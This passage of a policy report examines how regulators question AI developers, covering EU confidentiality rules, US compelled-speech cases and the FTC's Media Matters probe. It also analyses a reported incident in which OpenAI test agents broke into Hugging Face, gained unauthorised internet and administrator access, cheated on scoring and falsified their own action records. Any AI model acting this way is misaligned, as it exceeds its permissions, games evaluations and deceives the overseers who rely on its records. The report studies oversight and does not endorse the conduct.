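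An official can avoid part of the problem by asking about models already on the market. If OpenAI sells a model in Europe, the AI Office can ask what its tests found and how it fixed the problems, because the answers are relevant to whether the product is safe now. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, in which they promised to reassess risks after serious incidents. The AI Office could ask for the reassessment that followed the Hugging Face break-in without first settling whether Article 2(8) covers it.

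Another remedy is to let victims sue. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the AI Act, argue that Europeans are "unprotected" during testing because the EU shelved its plans for AI liability rules. Lawmakers are split over reviving them, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The shelved proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence, but only about systems the AI Act classes as high-risk, so a company hacked by a test agent might have gained nothing from it.

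Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that under the EU's existing directive on liability for defective products, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. A court would then have to decide whether it is enough that the developer did not want an escape, or whether the developer must show what it did to prevent one. To show that, the developer would have to produce much of the evidence that Casar requested.

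### Confidential answers

A regulator can receive a complete answer and still be unable to publish it. In its 2025 order to chatbot companies, the FTC promised to report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously. If a company marks its reply "confidential", the agency generally has to give the company ten days' notice before disclosing the reply, which allows time to object. The label doesn't prove that the material deserves protection.

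Confidentiality encourages companies to be frank. An engineer is more likely to write "our filter fails on slang" if the sentence won't appear in a rival's advertisement, and FTC staff can act on it whether or not it is made public.

Combined figures can hide the company that most needs attention. Suppose one of the six corporate groups in the chatbot study mishandles 30 percent of messages from users in crisis, and the other five mishandle 2 percent. The average is just under 7 percent, which is not close to any group's actual rate. If the FTC published the range instead, parents would at least learn that one chatbot was far worse than the others, though not which one.

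The FTC can share confidential material more freely than it can publish it. It can give the material to state law-enforcement officials who certify that they will keep it confidential, and its confidentiality rules don't prevent it from answering a congressional committee. The states suing OpenAI could therefore ask the FTC for the company's answers about ChatGPT's "13+" rating. A parent, or a single member of Congress such as Casar, doesn't have the same access.

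In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*). This protection matters to companies because the AI Office can request source code when it evaluates a model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Act's preamble adds national security and the integrity of legal proceedings to the interests officials must protect (European Commission's *Recital 167*).

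A 2025 post on the Oxford Law Blogs argues that Article 78 favors companies because authorities may disclose information only where "strictly necessary", while a company can often block access just by asserting that something is secret. The first point is mistaken, because the Act applies "strictly necessary" to the data that authorities request, not to what they publish. The second is more convincing, since a regulator with a small staff may not have time to contest hundreds of secrecy claims, even weak ones.

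#### Trade secrets, security and legal advice

Information is a trade secret under EU law if it isn't generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A method for training a model can easily qualify, but a failure rate that the developer has advertised can't, because it is public. The number of test conversations behind that rate might still be secret, but it's hard to see how a competitor would profit from learning that there were 200 rather than 2,000.

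US public records law lets the government withhold more than trade secrets. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information can be confidential if a company customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The company doesn't have to show that publication would cause it substantial competitive harm, so an embarrassing error rate could qualify.

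Some details are dangerous to publish, whether or not they are valuable. If a developer publishes exactly how an agent escaped, someone could use the same weakness before it is fixed. This is a reason to withhold the method, but not the number of escapes, their dates or how long staff took to notice them. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a regulator could set a similar deadline for releasing the withheld details.

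Legal privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks advice from a lawyer. US law also protects documents prepared for a lawsuit. People need to be able to describe their mistakes to a lawyer without creating evidence against themselves. A company could abuse these protections by having its lawyers commission every safety investigation so it can withhold the reports.

Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, however. OpenAI could refuse to hand over a lawyer's memo about the break-in, but it couldn't use privilege to withhold the date its staff first noticed the break-in. A lawyer's involvement doesn't always make a report privileged, either. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to give a security firm's report to customers who were suing it. The bank's lawyers had arranged the work, but the court found that the bank would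 have needed a similar report anyway.

Investigators can also require a list of the documents a company has withheld, with the date, author and general subject of each. The list can be useful even though the documents stay secret. For example, it might show 40 memos about an incident, all dated in the week before the company assured the public that its agents were contained. In EU competition cases, advice from a company's own employed lawyers isn't privileged. If courts apply the same rule to the AI Act, a developer might have to show the AI Office an email that it could withhold from the FTC.

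#### Three ways to release an answer

Regulators can publish a summary of an answer, publish the answer with parts blacked out, or publish nothing. A company might report, for example, that its filter missed 60 of 400 test messages about suicide, and that most of the missed messages used a particular slang term.

| Form | What the public might read | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | "One company's filter missed 10 to 20 percent of messages about suicide" | The company, the size of the test and the weakness |
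| Redacted reply | "Our filter missed 60 of 400 test messages, most of which used the term [redacted]" | The slang term |
| Unpublished reply | At most, that the regulator asked | Everything else |

A redacted reply is usually the best of the three. It withholds from the public the one detail that could help someone get around the filter, but still lets readers calculate the 15 percent failure rate and judge the sample for themselves.

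Summaries can also introduce mistakes, such as eSafety's conflicting figures for the share of Nomi's models whose replies weren't checked. A redacted copy of Nomi's answer would have let readers resolve the conflict.

Redaction is open to misuse because companies usually propose the cuts. Senator Hawley accused OpenAI of removing important details from its report on the Hugging Face break-in, and outsiders can't tell whether publishing those details would have been dangerous or merely embarrassing. A regulator can make unjustified cuts harder by requiring a reason for each one. The EU's Digital Services Act already does this for the audit reports that very large online platforms must publish. A platform may remove confidential passages from the public version, but it must send the Commission the full report and explain the removals.

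The SEC publishes its correspondence with companies but lets them request confidential treatment for parts of their replies. The public version shows where text was omitted, so an investor who reads "our model refused [***] percent of dangerous requests" knows that a figure exists.

### When a required answer counts as compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, so companies can use it to challenge laws that require them to publish information. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided the leading case for online services, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in September 2024.

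A California law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report twice a year to the state's attorney general, who would publish the reports. Each company had to state whether and how its terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. It also had to explain how it enforced its rules and report how many posts it had flagged and acted on in each category. X Corp argued that this forced it to take positions on contested political questions.

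US courts are fairly lenient when a law requires a business to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services in its advertising. They are much stricter when a law compels other kinds of speech. The state must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass that test.

X Corp lost in the trial court, but the Ninth Circuit found the company likely to win. The judges applied strict scrutiny because the reports weren't advertisements and didn't propose a sale. They also thought that a company expresses an opinion on a controversial subject when it describes how it defines hate speech, even if its terms of service already contain the definition. In their view, California had gone further than necessary, because it could have asked companies whether they moderated a category without making them define it. In February 2025,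 the state settled and agreed not to enforce the disputed parts of the law.

The ruling protects companies from the real risk that a government will use reporting requirements to influence what their chatbots say. For example, a government that dislikes a chatbot's perceived politics could order its developer to report the monthly share of "unpatriotic" replies. The developer would have to adopt the government's idea of patriotism to count them, and it would be under pressure to reduce the number even if there were no penalty for a high one.

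The Ninth Circuit included AB 587's counts of flagged posts among the parts it considered likely unconstitutional, because the counts depended on the law's contested content categories. The ruling's reasoning can therefore apply to numerical safety metrics, but how far it extends probably depends on what a company has to count.

| Question from a US official | Likely strength of a compelled-speech objection | Reason |
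|---|---|---|
| What share of your chatbot's replies contained hate speech? | Strong | The company has to take a position on a contested category |
| How harmful is your chatbot to teenagers? | Fairly strong | The answer is largely an opinion |
| What share of replies to suicidal test users included a crisis line? | Weak | Anyone can check whether a reply includes one |
| How many of the cases behind your published 0.07 percent did a person review? | Very weak | The company chose the category and published the figure |

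The second row reflects another Ninth Circuit ruling, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, from August 2024. The case concerned a California law covering online services that children were likely to use. The law required companies to assess whether the design of their services could expose children to harmful content, and to give these assessments to the attorney general on request. The state would have kept the assessments confidential, but the court still found the requirement likely unconstitutional. A regulator therefore can't count on avoiding a First Amendment challenge by promising not to publish the answers.

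A dispute over two California climate laws gives some support to the distinction between measurements and opinions. One law requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and the other requires them to describe the financial risks they face from climate change. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit blocked the financial risk law during an appeal but not the emissions law. The court didn't give reasons, so it may have treated the laws differently for a simpler reason, such as the risk reports being due much sooner.

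The most direct test of an AI disclosure law so far concerns training data. xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their models. xAI claimed that the law compelled speech and exposed trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal district judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The ruling helps California, but it is a preliminary decision by one trial judge that doesn't bind other courts, and it concerns summaries of training data rather than safety rates.

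The main drawback of *X Corp. v. Bonta* is that officials lose comparable figures. To find out which of five chatbots produces the most hateful replies, they need all five developers to use the same definition, and a US state takes a legal risk by imposing one. The Ninth Circuit suggested a partial solution when it mentioned that a company might have to disclose a sample of removed posts without explaining its decisions. An official could similarly request 500 randomly chosen replies from each developer and have the same experts grade them all, so that the opinion expressed is the experts' rather than the developer's.

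An investigation into a particular claim is easier to defend under the First Amendment than a law that requires regular public reports. The First Amendment doesn't protect false or misleading advertising, and a demand for evidence helps the FTC find out whether a claim is misleading. An official who asks OpenAI how it arrived at a published figure is also asking about a subject OpenAI has already chosen to discuss. The First Amendment doesn't limit the AI Office or eSafety, because it restricts only American governments.

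### Demands that punish critics

A demand for documents can hurt the recipient even if no lawsuit follows. A large developer can afford lawyers to review millions of emails, but a small research group may have to stop its other work to comply. An official could therefore use a demand to punish someone for an opinion.

Media Matters for America, a left-leaning group that monitors the media, accused the FTC of doing this. In November 2023, the group reported that X was placing advertisements for companies such as Apple and IBM next to pro-Nazi posts. Elon Musk, X's owner, threatened a "thermonuclear lawsuit" (Sullum, 2026, *The FTC's Probe of Media Matters for America Is a Blatant Assault*). The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri opened investigations, which federal courts blocked on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025, the FTC issued a civil investigative demand for the group's internal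 documents, including financial records and journalistic material.

The FTC said it was investigating "potentially unlawful advertiser boycotts". Companies can break competition law by agreeing with one another not to do business with someone. Before becoming FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson argued that a coordinated refusal to advertise on X could be illegal for that reason. If advertisers had made such an agreement and Media Matters had helped organize it, the group's records would have been relevant evidence.

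The FTC can send demands to people it doesn't suspect of wrongdoing, so Sullum's objection that it has no authority to regulate nonprofits such as Media Matters is weaker than it sounds. His other evidence is more troubling for the agency. The FTC didn't explain its demand until Media Matters challenged it in court. Ferguson had boasted of standing up to "the radical left" and, as chairman, had hired several outspoken critics of Media Matters as senior staff.

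Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found this kind of evidence persuasive. In August 2025, she blocked the demand while the case continued, finding that "retaliatory animus" had probably motivated the FTC, according to Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC's Politically Motivated Attack* (2025). In October, an appeals court declined to suspend her order.

The FTC also argued that Media Matters had gone to court too early, because a recipient should raise its objections only once the agency asks a judge to enforce the demand. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks D.C. Circuit to Affirm that Courts Can Hear Constitutional Cases* (2026) replied that the FTC might never go to court. The alliance, which campaigns against the power of federal agencies, took no position on whether the FTC had retaliated. But its practical objection is right, because a group could spend years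 under threat of enforcement, with nervous donors and sources, and never get a hearing.

The appeals court never had to resolve these arguments. On May 4, 2026, Media Matters announced a legally binding settlement in which the FTC promised not to reissue the demand or send a similar one (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Swears Off Media Matters' Boycott Probe, Forever*). In *Fight, Don't Fold*, the group's president, Carusone, called it a "complete and total victory" and wrote that the FTC had also stated that Media Matters wasn't the target of any investigation. The settlement favored Media Matters, but it isn't a final ruling that the FTC retaliated, and Judge Sooknanan had found only that retaliation was likely.

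Recipients of future demands may find it easier to challenge them in court. Shortly before the settlement, the Supreme Court ruled in favor of an anti-abortion pregnancy center in another dispute over a government demand. Media Matters argued that the ruling supported its right to challenge the FTC before the agency tried to enforce its demand (Dreid, 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*). NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has brought a related case. In October 2026, appeals judges asked its lawyer what harm the FTC's actions had caused it (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

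The same officials now question AI developers. Ferguson leads the FTC, which is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general who investigated Media Matters, also obtained the settlement with Pieces and sued OpenAI. Their conduct toward Media Matters doesn't show that the AI cases are improper, and asking a company to support an advertised error rate is ordinary consumer protection, whoever asks. But a developer that has criticized the government can cite that conduct if it claims retaliation, and outside researchers have more reason to worry about publishing unwelcome findings.

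A developer with something to hide can also invoke the protection against retaliation. Judge Sooknanan's order came almost three months after the FTC's demand, and the case lasted almost a year. If a case over a safety claim took that long, the developer could have retired the model before it ended.

Regulators can make an accusation of political motive less believable by keeping their demands close to the claims they are investigating. If the FTC quotes a sentence from OpenAI's website, asks for the evidence behind it and sends the same questions to competitors that made similar claims, a judge will have little reason to suspect such a motive. A request for records of a developer's donations or contacts with journalists would be much harder to justify.

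## What a written answer cannot prove, and how it can be checked

A regulator can ask a narrow and fair question, get an honest answer, and still come away believing something false. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced a break-in. About 700 OpenAI agents had attacked the company the previous weekend, but OpenAI did not yet know this. The next day, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. If a senator had asked OpenAI that day whether its agents had broken into another company's systems, "not that we know of" would have been a truthful answer.

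An answer can look truthful and still hide any of four problems. The company may not know the truth, may have picked which results to show, may have used a test that doesn't predict what happens in real use, or may have changed the model since the test. The Hugging Face break-in offers evidence on all four, partly because OpenAI let outside researchers examine it.

### What OpenAI didn't know

OpenAI describes several earlier warnings in its technical report of August 26. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to a test in which agents were using such a board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline,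 made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early signals as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI writes, more mildly, that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

A company's answer also depends on who is asked. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response had not grasped that the message board existed or why it mattered. If a regulator had asked those leaders on July 6 whether agents were communicating without permission, they could honestly have said no, although colleagues had seen it happen six weeks earlier.

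An official can reduce this risk by asking who looked for the answer and where. A developer that writes "We are not aware of any" may have searched for a month or not at all. If it writes "Our security team searched 30 days of network logs", the official can see what the search left out, such as earlier events.

Asking early doesn't help if the company doesn't know the answers yet. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about the break-in by saying the company was still investigating. That was probably true, and the detailed answers took another month.

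### Two reports on one break-in

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves but could ask for more data.

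METR published its report on the same day as OpenAI's.

| | OpenAI's technical report | METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Period | May to July, and OpenAI's response | Mostly July 7 to 13 |
| Missed warnings | Described | Outside the agreed scope |
| Why agents attacked Hugging Face | To find solutions to their test tasks | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |
| Later takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems | Described | Outside the agreed scope |
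| OpenAI's planned fixes | Described | Outside the agreed scope |
| Control over the text | OpenAI wrote it | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

The two reports differ most on motive. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to find or steal solutions. METR found that many agents could already produce the required answers by cheating, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could make the cheating look legitimate. METR used an AI model to sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 were mainly interested in the scoring, and about 30 in solutions or other agents' records. These numbers are rough because METR didn't have time to check the sorting carefully. But OpenAI's blog post of the same day also says the agents continued because they were worried about the scoring.

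What OpenAI needs to fix depends on why its agents attacked Hugging Face. If agents attack to get a test's answers, a developer can hide the answers better. If they attack to fool the scoring, the developer also has reason to doubt scores it has already published from similar tests. An official who had asked OpenAI in writing about the motive might have been told only that the agents were looking for the answers.

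METR also found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. A written question would probably have missed this. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Companies rely on such records when they tell a regulator what their agents did, so regulators have reason to ask whether the agents could have altered them.

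METR's investigation had serious limits. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires, among other things, the ability to run every model involved, complete records, staff interviews and searches of the training data. METR got the interviews and most of the records, but it couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. METR also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check the report's claims.

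The transcripts were so long that METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. METR found that Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. METR didn't catch Sol lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if Sol had.

Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report leaves out the instructions it gave the agents. METR writes that the instructions clearly restricted agents to one intended weakness in an assigned target, which suggests that the agents knew they were breaking the rules. Readers cannot check this description against the instructions, but relying on METR for it is better than relying on OpenAI.

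### How a selection can mislead

A company can mislead a regulator with results that are all accurate. Suppose a developer tests a useless safeguard 20 times, and each test has a 5 percent chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the developer reports only a test that appeared to succeed, every number in its answer will be correct. An official should therefore ask how many tests the developer ran and request all the results.

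METR found a way to check whether it was seeing everything. For its first two visits, OpenAI gave it about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. METR picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. It then looked for the agents that had written those messages and found only three of them among the transcripts.

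With a sample of only 15, a result of three is consistent with the transcripts covering anywhere from 4 to 48 percent of the activity. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and could trace 25 percent. The selected transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity, after allowing for some messages that OpenAI had failed to match.

OpenAI searched for transcripts with signs of a break-in, which should have turned up some of the worst behavior, so the selection was not necessarily flattering. But METR did not learn that agents had successfully falsified records until it received a fuller set, which OpenAI provided after METR wrote in a draft that it had probably seen only a minority of the activity. METR estimates that the final set covered slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. METR's freedom to describe the gap may have mattered as much as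 its access, because OpenAI had earlier chosen to go ahead with the smaller set.

Regulators could use METR's method on much simpler records. An official could ask a chatbot company for its user complaints and, separately, for its list of harmful replies. The official, not the company, should then randomly choose 100 complaints about harmful replies. If only 40 of those replies are on the list, it is missing roughly 60 percent of the harmful replies that users complained about.

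OpenAI also chose the dates that METR could investigate, June 26 to July 13. It said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to the internal service that day, and July 13 because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. But these dates exclude the warnings in May and the week after July 13, when agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Platformer points out that it isn't known what happened after that. OpenAI's security looks especially poor in both excluded periods. OpenAI disclosed them in its own report, but METR didn't independently check that account.

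### Tests that don't match the product

OpenAI tested the models without the safeguards it uses in ChatGPT. After the break-in, it created a test to measure how often models compromise computer systems during the same kind of cybersecurity exercise. It reports that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the models run with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

This is reassuring for customers, but "can" suggests that a 100-fold reduction is the best result rather than the typical one, and OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate. If agents compromised a system in 1 percent of tasks without the safeguards and 0.01 percent with them, a million similar tasks would still lead to 100 compromises. The reduction may also be different for ordinary work, such as booking travel, so an official has to ask whether the test measures the behavior that matters.

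The figure also doesn't cover models that OpenAI runs without those safeguards, and those were the models that attacked Hugging Face. A regulator that asked only about the product could get an accurate, reassuring answer that left those models out.

OpenAI ran its automatic review system on records from the break-in and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, but the company already knew where to look. An official could ask how long a person would have taken to respond to the flags. The official could also ask how many harmless actions the system flags, because staff may ignore a system that raises constant false alarms.

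Even a realistic test can go out of date. OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorized communication between agents became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the main model. A test early in that run would have made the finished model look safer than it was. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests can also come too late. Outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, so they miss problems that arise while the company is developing and using it. Apollo sells its expertise as an evaluator and would benefit from more access, but the Hugging Face break-in supports its argument.

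Models in the same family can also be trained differently. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access to OpenAI's software service. OpenAI stresses that this model came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but had different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behavior. Astra may therefore be safer, but a developer that sets aside a related model's bad results for this reason shouldn't rely on that model's good results either. An official should ask what the developer changed after each test, and whether it ran the test again.

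### Checks that go further

The following checks would give regulators or the public something beyond the company's written word.

| Check | Access | Main cost | Main weakness | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act | The model, including source code | Expert testers and computing | May miss models the developer has retired or never released | Power in force, but no evaluation made public |
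| Sworn testimony | What a witness knows | Lawyers' and witnesses' time | An honest witness may not know | FTC has demanded it |
| Annual audits under Illinois's SB 315 | Records and practices | A new audit every year | Incidents can develop between audits | Required from 2028 |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal tools, staff and tests | Full-time experts at each company | The company agrees to the terms and can change its mind | In use at Anthropic, starting at OpenAI |
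| Testing by the UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers provide | A permanent team of government experts | Developers choose whether to take part | In use |

Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model if the developer's answers are insufficient or if the scientists who advise the office raise an alert about serious risks. According to Christoph, the office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through its API or other technical means. It can first hold a structured dialogue with the developer about internal tests and safeguards, which would be a good way to learn which version to test and how the product is set up.

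Article 92 is most useful when an official doubts that a developer's test predicts real use, because the office could run its own test conversations with the model. Article 92 would be less useful for finding out what agents did last July, because a new test can't recover a missing record. The dispute over whether the Act covers models still in testing could also delay access to the models that cause concern.

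Sworn testimony, which the FTC has demanded from Anthropic executives, can help establish what happened, but witnesses are penalized only for lying. The leaders who handled OpenAI's July 5 incident could have sworn truthfully that they didn't know about the message board. An investigator would have learned more from the team that noticed it in May, so it's better to find out who saw the evidence before deciding whom to question.

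Annual audits suit problems that develop slowly. An auditor could check whether a developer reports all its test results or follows its own rules for approving a release. The Hugging Face case developed in about ten weeks, from the agents' first message in May to OpenAI's discovery in July, so an audit every January could have missed it while it was happening. If companies choose and pay their auditors, as they do in financial auditing, the auditors may also be reluctant to upset them.

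#### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has gone furthest with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company. On October 15, 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six team members have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built.

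METR doesn't need Anthropic's permission to publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified. These are much better terms than METR had for the Hugging Face investigation, when OpenAI could remove anything that wasn't already public.

Anthropic's other evaluators don't all have this freedom. At the lowest of its three levels, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. "Independently evaluated" could describe either arrangement, so an official who reads it should ask what the evaluator could see and who could block publication.

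OpenAI is further behind. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On November 16 the company signed agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He thinks OpenAI may instead be meeting the weaker commitment it made in a White House accord. If so, OpenAI has quietly replaced Altman's promise with a weaker one, and an official would notice only by comparing the agreements with his original statement.

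Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company admits the comparison isn't perfect. The most important difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. The examiners' regulator can also order changes, while METR can only publish.

Another difference is the number of people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's company works in security and AI, so he has a stake in the issue, but METR's experience at OpenAI supports his view. Three people spent six days on site with seven agreed questions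 about one incident and still left important lines of inquiry unfinished.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims, which could be a better use of their time. For example, if a developer claims that its monitors cover every agent it runs, an evaluator could check 200 randomly chosen runs for monitoring records. A single missing record would disprove the claim. If all 200 had records, up to about 1.5 percent of runs could still plausibly be unmonitored.

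#### Testing by governments

The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models with developers' cooperation, but it can use methods a company hasn't seen and doesn't depend on that company for money. METR cites an incident report from the institute as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. This helps an official judge whether OpenAI's problem was unusual, which OpenAI couldn't have determined from its own records.

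The institute can't force a developer to hand over a model, so it may get the version the developer wants it to test. If the developer updates the model the day after testing ends, the results will be accurate only for a version that is no longer in use.

### Too few people to check

The AI Office has the legal power to demand access, but it also needs enough experts to use that access. Christoph describes its unit for the most capable models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

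The AI Office sent its safety questions to about ten developers in August. If it placed six people at each, as METR has done at Anthropic, it would need 60 people, more than a third of the recommended staff of 160. The rest would have to handle everything else, including copyright and incident reports. Christoph also warned in May that planned changes to EU law would give the office more work, including supervising AI products made by the developer of the underlying model.

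Computing is expensive too. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days at OpenAI, which provided it for free. Similar investigations at ten developers would use about $4 million worth. A regulator could avoid this cost by accepting free computing from the company it is investigating, but it would then rely on that company for its tools as well as its evidence.

More staff and computing wouldn't remove every bottleneck. METR's AI tools produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the three investigators could check. METR has also become a bottleneck. It investigated the Hugging Face break-in, works inside Anthropic and has signed an agreement with OpenAI. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that METR is also part of the FTC's investigation. If METR tends to miss some kind of problem, several of the best available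 checks may miss it too.

A regulator that can't check every answer can check some at random. Suppose the AI Office receives 200 answers, then picks ten at random to investigate. A company that has exaggerated one answer has a 5 percent chance of being caught. If it has exaggerated 20, the chance is about 66 percent. Random checks work best against habitual exaggeration, so the office would also need to choose some answers based on what is at stake.

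### Whether questions discourage disclosure

Developers have a serious objection to this scrutiny because the companies that disclose most give officials the most to question. If openness leads to letters, subpoenas and lawsuits, companies may publish less. OpenAI's figures on users in distress drew criticism that a competitor with the same problem and no published figures would have escaped.

Consumer law also gives developers a reason to say less about safety. The FTC can challenge a claim that a model resists 99 percent of attacks, but if the developer says nothing about attacks, the FTC has no claim to challenge unless the silence itself misleads customers.

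METR provides some direct evidence that this worry affects what the public reads. In a footnote, METR says it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators after future incidents. It says this affected judgment calls about drafting, editing and redactions, although it stands by its main conclusions. So even an evaluator that accepted no fee had a reason to be gentle with the company. METR doesn't specify there which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

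However, heavy scrutiny evidently didn't make Anthropic or OpenAI deny access to outsiders. Anthropic announced METR's expanded access on October 15, one day after the FTC sent it a demand for documents. OpenAI signed with its four evaluators ten days after the AI Office's second round of questions, while several states were suing the company. But both companies had made public commitments in September, so backing out would have been embarrassing, and Mowshowitz's criticism suggests that OpenAI may have partly backed out.

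The circumstances of OpenAI's original disclosure also weaken the objection. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI because Hugging Face might have identified it first. Companies have a stronger incentive to stay quiet about incidents that never leave their own systems. Outsiders are least likely to discover those incidents, so any loss of voluntary disclosure could be hard to notice.

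The usual reply is that governments should require every developer to disclose the same information. Companies would then no longer stand out for admitting failures or benefit from staying silent, and officials could compare them more easily.

This reply is right about companies that know of a problem and would prefer not to mention it, but it works less well for companies that don't look for problems. If developer A has 20 incidents and detects 18, while developer B has 40 and detects 10, A will look worse under identical reporting rules even though it is safer and more careful. A fair rule would also have to require a minimum level of monitoring, and somebody would have to check it, for example by staging harmless incidents and counting how many each company notices.

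In Europe so far, a legal duty to report incidents hasn't been enough by itself. The AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents, yet the Commission learned of some cases from the press and considered one of OpenAI's reports missing. Required forms can also narrow what companies publish. A developer that must report its number of incidents might stop writing about near misses, which the forms don't cover.

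The Commission has also tried to reward openness. Christoph reports that in its guidelines the Commission promises to place more trust in companies that sign the voluntary code of practice, and that companies that don't sign, such as Meta, can expect more requests for information and will have to provide more detail. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed but still received the AI Office's additional questions in November. That may be fair, since both had disclosed serious incidents, but a developer deciding whether to sign could conclude that signing offers little protection.

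No available evidence measures how much information developers have withheld because they feared questions. The fall in transparency scores between 2024 and 2025 doesn't show this, because companies had other reasons to become more secretive. A better test would use a fixed list of items to track what developers publish before and after a regulator questions them, then compare any change with that at similar companies that weren't questioned.

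Until someone does that, officials can at least avoid discouraging disclosure unnecessarily. If a regulator questions OpenAI about a failure rate it has published, it can send the same question to OpenAI's competitors, including those that have published nothing. It can also be more lenient about an incident that a company found and reported promptly than about one that a victim had to uncover.
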